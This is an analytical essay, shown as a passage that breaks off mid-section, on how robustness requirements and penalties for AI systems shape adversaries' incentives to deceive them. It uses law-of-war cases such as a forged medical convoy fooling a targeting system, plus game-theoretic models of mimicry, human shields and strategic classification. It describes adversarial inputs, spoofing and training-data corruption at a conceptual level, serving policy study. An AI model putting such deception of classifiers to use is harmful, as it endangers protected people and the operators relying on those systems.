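# How robustness requirements on AI shape adversaries' incentives to deceive

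## Robustness requirements, deception and protected status

Robustness requirements are rules, standards and tests that oblige an AI system to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it, or that penalize its operator when such an attempt succeeds. Governments have written them for credit scoring, medical devices and autonomous weapons. They are meant to make deception harder, but they may not make it less attractive, because the adversary, the party trying to fool the system, can also read the rules and choose a trick to suit them.

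The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by the lawyers Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, opens with a fictional attack. At dusk, a surveillance system detects a column of vehicles on a disputed road. The vehicles transmit humanitarian transponder codes, move the way medical evacuations usually move, and have digital signatures that match a register of protected vehicles. The system classifies the column as medical and recommends holding fire, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification. But the vehicles are unmanned carriers with no medics aboard. Minutes later they release loitering munitions (drones that circle before they strike), causing casualties among defenders who were not ready for an attack. The lawyers call this scenario a plausible trajectory for armies that automate target classification.

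The army that held fire is the deployer, meaning that it operates the system and answers for its errors. If the law punishes the army for being deceived, it will probably set the system to trust medical signals less, which could endanger real medical columns. If the law punishes only attacks on real medics, the army has a reason to hold fire whenever it is in doubt, which makes a forged signal more useful to the enemy.

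### The two errors and provoked harm

Holding fire on the false convoy is an example of *mistaken restraint*, which occurs when a false signal leads a system to hold back or grant a benefit. A bank's fraud filter makes the same error when it approves a transfer because a thief has imitated the account holder's habits.

*Mistaken action* is the opposite error, in which the system attacks, blocks or refuses someone entitled to protection or service. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* recounts that the aid worker had been loading water jugs into a car, and that the military reportedly mistook them for explosives. It is not publicly known whether an algorithm helped pick the target, but an automated system could make the same mistake. A bank's filter makes a similar mistake,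 with much lower stakes, when it freezes the account of a customer who is travelling.

*Provoked harm* is mistaken action that an adversary causes on purpose so that the deployer gets the blame. Nobody tricked the Americans into the Kabul strike, but an adversary could try to cause one like it. In June 2026 the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised this possibility in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. If an American autonomous weapon killed allied soldiers or local civilians, the host country might restrict or revoke US rights to its bases and airspace. Gallego argued that this prospect raises the risk that a foreign adversary will manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. He cites no case in which this has happened, and asks whether the Pentagon has assessed the danger. Just Security concedes a similar risk, that bad actors might misuse protective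 emblems or corrupt a system's training data to provoke public condemnation. In a civilian version, a hostile group could plant signs of fraud on the accounts of a bank's honest customers, wait for the filter to lock them out, and take the story to the newspapers.

So the adversary's goal matters a great deal. The thief wants money, and the commander of the false convoy wants to get close enough to strike. Both get what they want from the system's decision, whether or not anyone later fines the bank or court-martials an officer. An adversary who provokes harm wants the consequences that follow, such as the fine, the lawsuit or the lost airbase, and therefore gains more when the penalty on the deployer is heavier.

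Real cases will not always fit these categories. A trader who gets a competitor's listing removed from an online marketplace by filing false complaints has caused the marketplace to act mistakenly, but probably doesn't care whether anyone blames it. In war, one side may want both the military advantage and the other side's embarrassment.

The convoy's forged credentials might have fooled a human sentry as well, but software has a further weakness. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) relies on statistical patterns learned from examples, which may differ from the features a person would look at. A small, well-chosen change to an input, sometimes one that no person would notice, can therefore change how it is classified. Engineers call the altered input an *adversarial input* or adversarial example. The Lieber Institute article describes a vehicle broadcasting what seems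 to be random noise, which the opposing system classifies as a medical convoy. An adversary who can make a launcher register as an ambulance may also be able to make an ambulance register as a launcher.

### Tests, duties and penalties

Robustness requirements apply at different times. A *test before use* keeps a system out of service until it has been shown to resist certain attacks. A *continuing duty of care* binds the deployer for as long as the system runs, and generally requires it to do what it reasonably can. A *penalty after failure* punishes either the bad outcome or the breach that the outcome exposed.

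Tests, duties of care and penalties give adversaries different incentives. Someone planning an attack can study a test and look for what it leaves out. A duty of care is harder to plan around because it obliges the deployer to respond when the attacks change. An adversary can also deliberately trigger a penalty, which is very useful to someone who wants to hurt the deployer but of no use to a thief.

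Actual legal texts combine these kinds of requirement. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit assessment, hiring, education and law enforcement. The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military or national security purposes. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its lifecycle, so the article sets both a condition for entering the market and a continuing obligation. Paragraph 5 addresses deception directly by requiring resilience against unauthorized third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

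Article 15 does not specify which kind of mistake matters more. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but a single accuracy figure can combine wrongful approvals with wrongful refusals. Paragraph 4 suggests backup or "fail-safe" plans, but somebody still has to decide which failure is safe. A lender's system that refuses every doubtful application protects the lender from fraud but also turns away honest applicants with unusual records. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits a hacker better than a loan applicant who embellishes their own application. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and remarked that earlier scholarship had paid them little attention.

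The maximum fine for breaching Article 15, set elsewhere in the Act, is €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to myctrl.tools' compliance guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. The fine is for failing to build the system properly, so a provider whose well-built system is defeated by an ingenious new attack has not obviously broken the article. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, also may not be the company that operates it and gets fooled.

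None of this applies yet. Article 15 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

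The central text for American weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its requirements mostly apply before a weapon is used. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and developers must design any AI in it to resist adversarial attacks and spoofing, meaning counterfeit signals. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before it enters service. If the expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially, a modified version may need both approvals again. The armed services must also monitor whether changes in a system or its surroundings call for more testing. The directive sets no penalty when an enemy fools a system.

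Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review because an operator selects the targets. Certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack are also exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A bigger gap is that the directive does not cover unarmed platforms. If the surveillance system in the convoy scene carried no weapons, the component that the enemy fooled would fall outside the directive, unless the department treated the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a single system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that treating the chain that way would require a new definition.

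Of the two errors, the directive names only mistaken action, and it covers mistaken restraint only through the requirement to meet mission objectives. Its definition of "failure" is broad and lists spoofing and decoys among the causes. But minimizing failure means reducing "unintended engagements", roughly attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. The definition expressly rules out doing this by never engaging.

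This text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and robust, and also requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Its definition of robustness concerns performance across varied circumstances and does not mention an adversary. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, and the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public one.

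The clearest example of a continuing duty is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The United States has not joined the protocol, but an article in Just Security argues that customary law binds the country to corresponding duties. The article also argues that the Pentagon is falling short of them, because it has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognize humanitarian workers and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. If so, a system could pass its tests without anyone having checked whether it can recognize a red cross.

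Article 57 concerns only mistaken action. It imposes no penalty on a commander who spares a false ambulance, and any harm from that mistake comes from the enemy. Because the article requires only feasible precautions, a commander who made every reasonable check and was still deceived has not necessarily breached it. This is probably little comfort in a case of provoked harm, because a host government whose citizens have been killed can close an airbase whether or not the Americans took those precautions.

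No treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons adds to these rules. An attempt to start negotiating one failed in November 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that before the convention's review conference in Geneva, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. A group of seven countries wanted a draft a year sooner. In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, and halfway through the conference the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference nonetheless ended without a mandate to negotiate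 a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

### Perfidy, ruses and false emblems

The rules so far apply to the side that might be deceived, but the law of war also limits how a side may deceive its enemy. These limits are meant to preserve *protected status*, the standing of medics, civilians, surrendering soldiers and others whom an enemy must spare.

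Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. The standard example is feigning surrender in order to shoot the soldiers who come to accept it. Other examples are feigning wounds or civilian status, and wearing the uniform of the United Nations or a neutral state.

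Article 37 expressly permits *ruses of war*, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and false information, because they don't invite the enemy to rely on a legal protection. Soldiers may use an inflatable tank to draw a missile or a painted net to hide a gun, but disguising a munitions carrier as an ambulance does invite that reliance. The same distinction applies to adversarial inputs, at least in principle. A pattern that makes a tank register as a rock is camouflage, while one that makes it register as an ambulance looks a lot like perfidy. Lawyers disagree over whether a machine can hold the "confidence" described in Article 37, and over how far an army's own compliance with the law exposes it to such tricks.

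Article 37 also requires that somebody be killed, injured or captured. The false convoy would not have violated the article if it had driven through the lines, unloaded ammunition and gone home. On a literal reading, the same is true if its drones had destroyed only other machines. The Lieber Institute article notes that Israel and the United States, neither a party to the protocol, dispute the scope of this harm threshold.

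Article 38 closes part of the gap. It bans improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and the other emblems, signs and signals that the Conventions and the protocol provide for, along with deliberate misuse of the flag of truce and unauthorized use of the UN emblem. Such misuse is a violation even if nobody is harmed, because an emblem protects real medics only as long as soldiers assume it is genuine, and each fake they discover makes them less willing to assume so. But the ban covers only recognized signs and signals. A fighter in ordinary clothes displays none, so posing as a civilian to get past a checkpoint violates neither article if nobody is killed, injured or captured as a result.

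## How penalties change the payoff to deception

The bans on perfidy and false emblems bind the adversary, but an adversary willing to break them still has to decide whether a deception is worthwhile. A penalty on the deployer can change that decision, as two small models illustrate. Their numbers are arbitrary and could represent money or military advantage, so the models show the direction of a penalty's effect but not its size in any real case.

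### The adversary's break-even

Suppose that a trick works with probability *p* and costs the adversary *c* to attempt, counting the equipment, the time and any punishment the adversary expects. If it works, the adversary gains *B* directly, such as the money from a fraudulent transfer. The deployer also pays a penalty *L*, and each unit of that penalty is worth *w* to the adversary. A thief who doesn't care what happens to the bank has a *w* of zero. The trick is worth trying if

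*p*(*B* + *wL*) > *c*

Let *p* = 0.5, *B* = 2, *w* = 0.5 and *c* = 3. Without a penalty, the expected gain from deception is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is less than the cost, so the adversary does not attempt it. A penalty of 10 adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the payoff from success, which raises the expected gain to 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, more than the cost. Deception becomes worthwhile for the adversary once the penalty exceeds 8.

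The penalty, though, is meant to make the deployer build a better system. If it does and *p* falls to 0.3, the expected gain drops to 2.1 and deception is no longer worthwhile. With these numbers, the same is true of any *p* below about 0.43.

But 2.1 is still more than twice the adversary's expected gain before the penalty was introduced. Another adversary who could attempt the same trick at a cost of 1.5 would have left the old, weaker system alone but will attack the new one. To hold the expected gain at its original level of 1, the deployer would have to reduce *p* to one in seven.

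How much robustness is enough therefore depends on the adversary's motive. A thief with *w* = 0 loses from every fall in *p*, whatever the size of the fine. For someone who wants only to see the deployer punished (*B* = 0), doubling the penalty doubles the gain from a successful deception, so the deployer has to halve *p* to keep the expected gain the same. A penalty also adds to the incentive to deceive only if it applies to the error that the deception causes. A fine for approving fraudulent transfers doesn't help a group that wants a bank to lock out its honest customers.

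An ordinary thief can acquire a positive *w* through extortion, so saboteurs and hostile states are not the only attackers who have one. If an attacker can trigger a penalty of 10, the victim should be willing to pay up to 10 for silence, and splitting that sum evenly gives the attacker a *w* of 0.5 without any malice. Ransomware gangs, which break into companies' computers and demand payment, already do something like this. Schneier on Security's *Ransomware Gang Files SEC Complaint* (2023) describes a gang that complained to the US securities regulator that its victim had not disclosed the break-in within four days. According to The Record's *Pay our ransom instead of a GDPR fine*, another gang told its targets to pay the ransom or face fines under data protection law.

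Threatening to report victims to regulators no longer seems rare. *As ransomware gangs threaten physical harm, I am afraid of whats next* (2025) summarizes a survey of 1,500 security and IT professionals in which 47% said that attackers had threatened to file regulatory complaints. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a gang that notifies regulators and journalists while harassing executives and their families, and reports that some victims are paying.

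These cases show that attackers read the penalty rules and use them. They don't show that fines led to more break-ins, and none of the gangs had to fool an AI system. The wording of the rule matters because a company that reports a breach on time gives the gang no late disclosure to report to the regulator, but prompt reporting gives less protection against a fine for weak security.

In war, *w* can be positive simply because one side's loss is the other's gain. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, measured one such loss in Iraq, using declassified weekly counts of civilians' tips to Coalition and Iraqi forces in thirteen provinces from June 2007 to July 2008. Each additional civilian casualty the Coalition caused led to about 0.8 fewer tips the following week, and each one insurgents caused led to about 0.5 more. The estimates rely on the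 element of luck in whether a bullet or blast hits a bystander, and they held up with controls for local trends in the fighting.

A single tip could lead to a raid that captured weapons or prominent insurgents, so the insurgents stood to gain from the Coalition's mistakes. It is less clear that they could have gained by provoking those mistakes. If the neighbors learned that an insurgent had set up a killing, they might have blamed the insurgent, and tips would probably have gone up.

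The fall in *p* from 0.5 to 0.3 is an assumption too. Deployers have limited money and attention, and a penalty for one kind of error can draw both away from preventing the other kind. In *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, Adamson and Rentschler model a police officer who splits a fixed budget between patrolling, which interrupts thefts, and investigating, which makes it more likely that the culprit gets the punishment. The officer earns a bonus for each case cleared and risks a reprimand for each false conviction.

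When the reprimand is small, the officer patrols a lot and investigates carelessly, so thieves escape while other people are blamed. A stiffer reprimand can then reduce both theft and false convictions. Past a certain point, the officer spends so long on each investigation that patrols decrease and theft rises again. This result is theoretical and isn't backed by police data, but a bank's fraud team faces a similar choice between monitoring more transactions and investigating each suspicious one more carefully. A penalty for freezing honest customers' accounts could therefore raise or lower a thief's *p*, depending on how careless the bank already was.

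### A game of true and false signs

The break-even formula covers a single adversary and treats *p* as fixed. When many adversaries copy the same sign, *p* depends on how many do so, because each fake gives the deployer more reason to doubt other instances of the sign.

Suppose an army meets vehicles with medical signs, *g* of them genuine and *f* false, and can't tell which are which. It can honor each sign or attack the vehicle. If it attacks a genuine medic, it suffers a loss of *P*, which covers legal punishment, public outrage and the soldiers' guilt. Honoring a false sign leads to a loss of *D*, the damage the disguised enemy goes on to do. Correct decisions lead to no loss.

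The army can't sustain a policy of always honoring the sign or always attacking. If it always honored the sign, every enemy unit able to fake one would do so, and with enough fakes the army would do better to attack. If it always attacked, nobody would fake the sign, and the army would be shooting only at real medics. The outcome can be stable only if the army does equally well from honoring and attacking, and the enemy does equally well from faking and not faking. Game theorists call this a *mixed equilibrium*, because the army honors some signs and attacks others in a way the enemy can't predict.

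A sign picked at random is genuine with probability *g*/(*g* + *f*). Attacking it therefore costs the army *Pg*/(*g* + *f*) on average, and honoring it costs *Df*/(*g* + *f*). The two are equal when *Pg* = *Df*, which gives the number of false signs:

*f* = *gP*/*D*

With 20 genuine signs, *P* = 3 and *D* = 2, there are 30 false ones. Doubling *P* raises the number to 60, and doubling *D* instead lowers it to 15.

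The enemy's side of the bargain determines how often the army honors a sign. Let *B* now stand for what a mimic gains when the army honors its sign, and *C* for what it loses when the army attacks. If the army honors signs with probability *h*, a mimic can expect *hB* − (1 − *h*)*C*. Faking is no better and no worse than staying away, which pays zero, when

*h* = *C*/(*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 2 and *C* = 3, the army honors 60% of signs.

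| Army's losses | False signs | False signs as a share of all signs | Share of signs the army honors | Army's total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P* = 3, *D* = 2 | 30 | 60% | 60% | 60 |
| *P* = 6, *D* = 2 | 60 | 75% | 60% | 120 |
| *P* = 3, *D* = 4 | 15 | 43% | 60% | 60 |

Raising the penalty for attacking a real medic from 3 to 6 makes the medics no safer, since the army attacks 8 of the 20 either way. The heavier penalty makes the army hold fire more at first, but that attracts mimics, who keep coming until a sign is so unreliable that attacking looks as good as it did before. The army ends up worse off, facing twice as many fakes.

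Harsher sanctions on the mimics have a different effect. If *C* doubles to 6, there are still 30 false signs, because that number depends only on the army's losses and the number of real medics. But the army now honors 75% of signs and attacks 5 real medics instead of 8. Counting only false signs would miss this benefit.

Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, found much the same pattern in a related game, in which a government decides whether to investigate people who may be pretending to belong to another group. When the government investigates only some people, the proportion of mimics depends on how much an investigation costs, how well it works and how much harm a missed mimic does, but not on how badly the mimics want to pass. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* describes a version of the same feedback in harmless species that resemble poisonous ones.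 The resemblance protects them less as they become more common, because they make the warning less reliable.

Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, ran an experiment relevant to the army's side of the game. Thirty staff and students at a British university chose whether to attack or skip each of a series of small blue-and-yellow patterns. Genuine patterns had roughly equal amounts of the two colors, while imitations ranged from close matches to much bluer or yellower patterns. Participants gained a point for attacking an imitation and lost one for attacking a genuine pattern, which also triggered a wristband that gave some of them a mild electric shock and the others only a vibration.

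The participants who risked a shock spared cruder imitations. They were not detectably better at sparing the genuine patterns, but participants spared 93% of those overall, so there was little room to improve. The imitations were random and couldn't respond to incentives, so the experiment can't show whether a higher *P* would attract more mimics. It does suggest that a heavier penalty could make forgery easier by making cruder forgeries good enough, an effect the signs game leaves out.

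### When mimics are scarce

So far, we have assumed an unlimited supply of mimics in the signs game. Suppose instead that only 25 enemy units can fake the sign. That is fewer than 30, so all 25 fake it and the army still does best by honoring every sign. It loses 50 to the fakes and shoots no medics. Fearon's model has the same corner case, in which there are so few potential mimics that the government doesn't find it worthwhile to investigate, and everyone who wants to pass gets away with it.

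A higher penalty for attacking medics looks much better when only 40 units can fake the medics' sign. At *P* = 3, 30 of them fake it and the army attacks 40% of real medics. At *P* = 6, the army would tolerate up to 60 fakes, so all 40 units fake the sign and the army attacks no one who shows it. The higher penalty leads to ten more fakes but makes all 20 medics completely safe, a tradeoff many people would think well worth making.

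The number of adversaries who can produce a convincing sign therefore matters a lot. Anyone with paint can make a red cross. Forging transponder codes and a matching digital signature is harder, and perhaps only a few units could do it at first, but others could easily copy the software once somebody had written it.

The number of genuine signs may also fall, because medics who learn that the army attacks 40% of marked vehicles may remove their markings. If half of them did, the number of fakes would halve too, to 15, but the sign would protect fewer of the people it is meant for.

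Changing a rule can also cause harm before the two sides reach a new equilibrium. Suppose a new rule doubles *D* while 30 fakes are already on the road. The army now loses 2.4 on average by honoring a sign and 1.2 by attacking, so it attacks everything with a red cross, killing real medics, until enough mimics give up. Fearon simulated this kind of adjustment and found that behavior settles quickly if the government changes its rate of investigation in small steps, but overshoots and swings back if the steps are large. A software update that changes every sensor's threshold on the same day is a large step.

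Finally, the army needs to know roughly how many signs are false. The model likewise assumes that a government knows how good it is at catching mimics, which Fearon thinks may be its strongest assumption. A successful mimic usually leaves no trace, so a government can easily overrate its ability to catch them and investigate too little. The false convoy revealed itself by attacking, but one that only carried ammunition would have been recorded as a medical column.

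### Checking signs before acting

Some rules require the system to honor every sign, leaving the deployer no choice. Everyone who can mimic then does so. With 100 potential mimics, the army would never attack a medic, but it would lose 200, compared with 60 in the mixed equilibrium.

Self-driving cars are a milder example. Programmers commonly make them yield to pedestrians unconditionally, and Soni and Fox (2026) point out in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that pedestrians can learn to claim priority every time, until the car makes no progress. According to a UC Santa Cruz news article, Millard-Ball, who also used game theory to study crosswalks, expects pedestrians to be able to act "with impunity" around such cars. These pedestrians exploit the same kind of guarantee, though without deceiving anyone.

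Soni and Fox tested a small, credible threat as a remedy. The car can accept a tiny risk of a collision, or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close to the pedestrian. They tried this with a real vehicle under safety restrictions, and their model fitted the pedestrians' behavior well. The results suggested that people were trying to avoid the discomfort as well as the collision.

An army can't lawfully keep up a small random risk of shooting medics, but it can do something closer to the uncomfortable approach, which is to stop some of the vehicles and look inside. Suppose it checks a share *x* of signs and honors all the others, and that a check always gives the right answer. A mimic gains *B* if nobody checks it and loses *C* if somebody does, so it expects (1 − *x*)*B* − *xC*. That is zero or less when

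*x* ≥ *B*/(*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 2 and *C* = 3, the army must check at least 40% of signs, or slightly more to make mimicry clearly unprofitable. This is the same rate at which it attacked them in the mixed equilibrium. As long as a mimic loses as much from a check as from an attack, checks can replace attacks one for one, and no genuine medic gets shot. Once the mimics have gone, only the 20 genuine signs remain, so the army needs about eight checks. It does better than in the mixed equilibrium if each check reduces its payoff by less than 7.5.

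But successful checking looks like a waste of time, because every vehicle the army stops turns out to hold real medics, and a commander in a hurry will want to wave the next one through. Fearon shows that a government can gain by committing in advance to investigate everyone, because it would otherwise be tempted to investigate less once mimicry became rare. Airport screening works this way because the law requires the agency to screen every passenger. A liquor store can try to do the same with a policy of checking every customer's ID.

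Such commitments can be hard to keep up. Fearon notes that the US tax authority was auditing about one return in 130. If an audit always caught cheating, that rate would deter people only if they thought getting caught was about 130 times as bad as the gain from cheating. Fearon suspects that Congress holds the rate down because voters dislike audits. Armies and banks have their own reasons to dislike delay, so a deterrent rate that works on paper may not survive for long. (Game theorists call this family of problems *inspection games*, and experimenters have tested them on people.)

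Checks also miss some fakes. If a check catches only a fraction *a* of them, the army has to divide the required checking rate by *a*. If checks catch 80% of fakes, the army must check half of all signs instead of 40%. If they catch less than 40%, even checking every sign would not deter a mimic with these payoffs.

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, modeled imperfect detection more generally. In their game, a sender knows a fact and sends a message about it. A detector is more likely to raise an alarm if the message is false than if it is true. A receiver then guesses the fact. They proved that detectors tuned to catch a high share of lies encourage more honesty than detectors tuned to avoid false alarms. A regulator who penalizes deployers for challenging honest people may therefore push them toward the kind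 of detector that deters less lying.

Pawlick and colleagues also found, in numerical examples, that deceivers sometimes benefit from a more accurate detector. This result may not carry over to the red cross, where real medics want the army to guess right and a mimic caught at a checkpoint loses *C*. In the paper's game, every sender wants the receiver to guess wrong, and an alarm does not itself penalize a liar.

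An adversary can also attack the checking process. The phone lines Iraqis used to give tips to the authorities received more than 5,000 calls a day. According to US government documents cited by Shaver and Shapiro, three out of four were harassment or death threats. Press reports at the time described prank calls as an apparent attempt by insurgents to tie up the lines. An adversary could similarly flood a system that has to verify medical signs, sending fakes only to use up the inspectors' time.

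### Fighters who mingle with civilians

An armed group can choose how many of its fighters to hide among civilians, whereas a vehicle either shows a red cross or doesn't. *Human shields*, a set of slides on work in progress by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys (2026), models the armed group's choice. The fighters first choose *r*, the share of them who hide among civilians. The state sees this share and chooses how much violence to use in populated areas, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). Maximum violence kills a fraction *k* of the hidden fighters and lowers the state's payoff by θ (theta), which reflects how much the state minds using violence among civilians. Fighters who keep away from civilians face a separate risk of death, *q*.

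With maximum violence, the state therefore kills *rk* of the fighters but loses θ, so it attacks only if *rk* is greater than θ. If the fighters know θ, they mingle with civilians until *r* = θ/*k*. With θ = 0.4 and *k* = 0.8, half of them hide. The state would then kill 0.4 of the fighters and lose 0.4 by attacking, so it gains nothing and holds fire.

Adding a legal penalty of 0.2 for using violence among civilians raises the limit to (0.4 + 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, so three quarters of the fighters mingle. The penalty makes abusing civilian protection more attractive, but no civilian dies with or without it. The state is worse off because more of its enemies are out of reach. Better targeting lowers the limit, which would fall to 0.6 if *k* rose to 1 with the penalty still in place.

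Repealing the law would not end the use of human shields. *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law* (Dorf on Law, 2014) argues that many countries would hold back for moral reasons or to protect their public image, even if they could lawfully kill any number of shields. In Humphreys's terms, θ is still 0.4 when the legal cost is zero, and half the fighters still mingle with civilians.

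This changes when the fighters don't know θ. The following simplified example is not Humphreys's own and leaves out reputation. Suppose the fighters think θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, so its average is still 0.4. If a quarter of them mingle with civilians, neither kind of state attacks. If three quarters do, the harsher state attacks and the milder one doesn't. Suppose also that life away from civilians is dangerous (*q* = 0.8) and that the fighters count maximum violence among civilians as a loss of 0.1. Having a quarter mingle is then worth 0.40 to them and having three quarters mingle is worth 0.45, so they choose the second, and civilians come under attack half the time.

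In this example, the legal cost of 0.2 helps by raising the two limits to 0.5 and 1, which makes playing safe worth 0.60 and gambling worth 0.55. Half the fighters mingle instead of three quarters, and the state never attacks. But this result is fragile, because if *q* were 0.95, the fighters would gamble with or without the law, and the law would only increase the share who mingle from three quarters to all.

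In Humphreys's fuller version, civilians also don't know what kind of state they face, and both sides care what civilians conclude. The most abusive states attack, which reveals their type, while more moderate states hold fire and civilians can't tell them apart. Concern for reputation makes a state less violent, but it also gives fighters more reason to mingle with civilians, since an attack would damage that reputation. Humphreys conjectures that lowering the legal cost would reduce mingling when everyone knows θ and increase violence when they don't. The second effect is the stronger argument for keeping the law, because states don't disclose their θ.

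The finding that nobody dies under full information fails, Humphreys notes, if the cost of violence is convex, meaning that each further step costs the state more than the one before. The first small amount may then cost so little that the state uses some even when everyone knows its preferences. The finding still holds if each further step costs less. Under the model's payoffs, it can also fail when attacks on crowds kill few fighters and the alternative hiding places are deadly. For example, if θ = 0.1, *k* = 0.2, *q* = 0.9 and the fighters have no concern for civilians, they do better to mingle completely and accept the attacks than to stop at the limit of one half.

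The model also treats every fighter as equally valuable to the state. *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014) argues that shields work only when the attacker respects civilians' immunity and the target is fairly minor, such as an arms depot rather than a missile launcher ready to fire. The first condition corresponds to a positive θ. The second can be added by changing how much killing each fighter is worth to the state. Doubling that value would lower the limit in the original example from one half to one quarter.

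In most of these cases the fighters want the state to hold fire. Humphreys also looks for conditions under which they would mingle *because* they expected an attack, which is a case of provoked harm. These conditions are fairly narrow. The fighters must care more about reputation than the state does, and apparently must already be relatively popular. Civilians must also not take a humane state as evidence that the fighters are inhumane. If both sides care equally about reputation, Humphreys finds no equilibrium in which fighters always mingle to draw fire.

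## Models of people adapting to a classifier

*Strategic classification* is the study of classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision. A loan applicant, for example, can raise a credit score by a few points or by many, with larger changes taking more money or effort, whereas faking a medical sign is all or nothing. Most of the field's examples come from lending, hiring and university admissions, where the subject hopes for mistaken restraint, such as a loan to somebody who won't repay it.

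*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the model that most later work builds on. In one of its examples, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office could in theory use it to assess applicants. But books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could buy books that nobody reads.

The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds after seeing it. The designer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting subjects, and each subject may then change some features before applying. The designer wants to make as many correct decisions as possible. The correct decision depends on the subject's original features, because adding books to a home, for example, doesn't make a child a better student.

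A subject's *best response* is the change that gives them the largest gain after subtracting its cost. People do nothing if the rule already accepts them or if acceptance would cost more than it is worth. Everyone else makes the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted. A rule's *strategic loss* on a subject is 1 if the decision after the best response is wrong and 0 if it is right. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that gaming can harm the designer only when the subject is unqualified. A qualified person who games the rule gets the correct decision, so the loss is 0 regardless of what the change cost them.

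Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer had already modeled this kind of problem as a Stackelberg game in 2011, and other researchers had applied game theory to spam filters as early as 2004. Hardt and colleagues added guarantees about how well a rule learned from a sample would perform on the whole population. They proved that a designer can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule for certain simple costs, such as the price of additional books. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

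They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, simulating the spammers' responses from a rough estimate of how hard each change would be for them. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the spammers gamed it only a little.

Gaming in this sense can be legal, as buying books is. It differs from improvement, which changes the qualification itself. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) contrasts cheating on an exam with studying hard for it. The models below mostly assume that every change is gaming.

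### A threshold example

Suppose a bank gives applicants scores from 0 to 20, with ten people spread evenly over each one-point interval. Only those with a true score of at least 10 will repay a loan. A loan is worth 1 to every applicant, and raising a score by one point costs 0.5, so an applicant would raise their score by at most 2 points to get a loan.

If the bank publishes a threshold of 10, the 20 people between 8 and 10 raise their scores and get loans. If it publishes 12, nobody below 10 gains by reaching it. For a person at 9, for example, it would cost 1.5 to get a loan worth 1. The bank now makes no mistakes, but the 20 applicants between 10 and 12, who would all have repaid, have to raise their scores to get loans they already deserved. This costs 0.75 for someone at 10.5 and 0.25 for someone at 11.5.

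| Published threshold | Bad borrowers accepted | Good borrowers refused | Spent by bad borrowers | Spent by good borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 13 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

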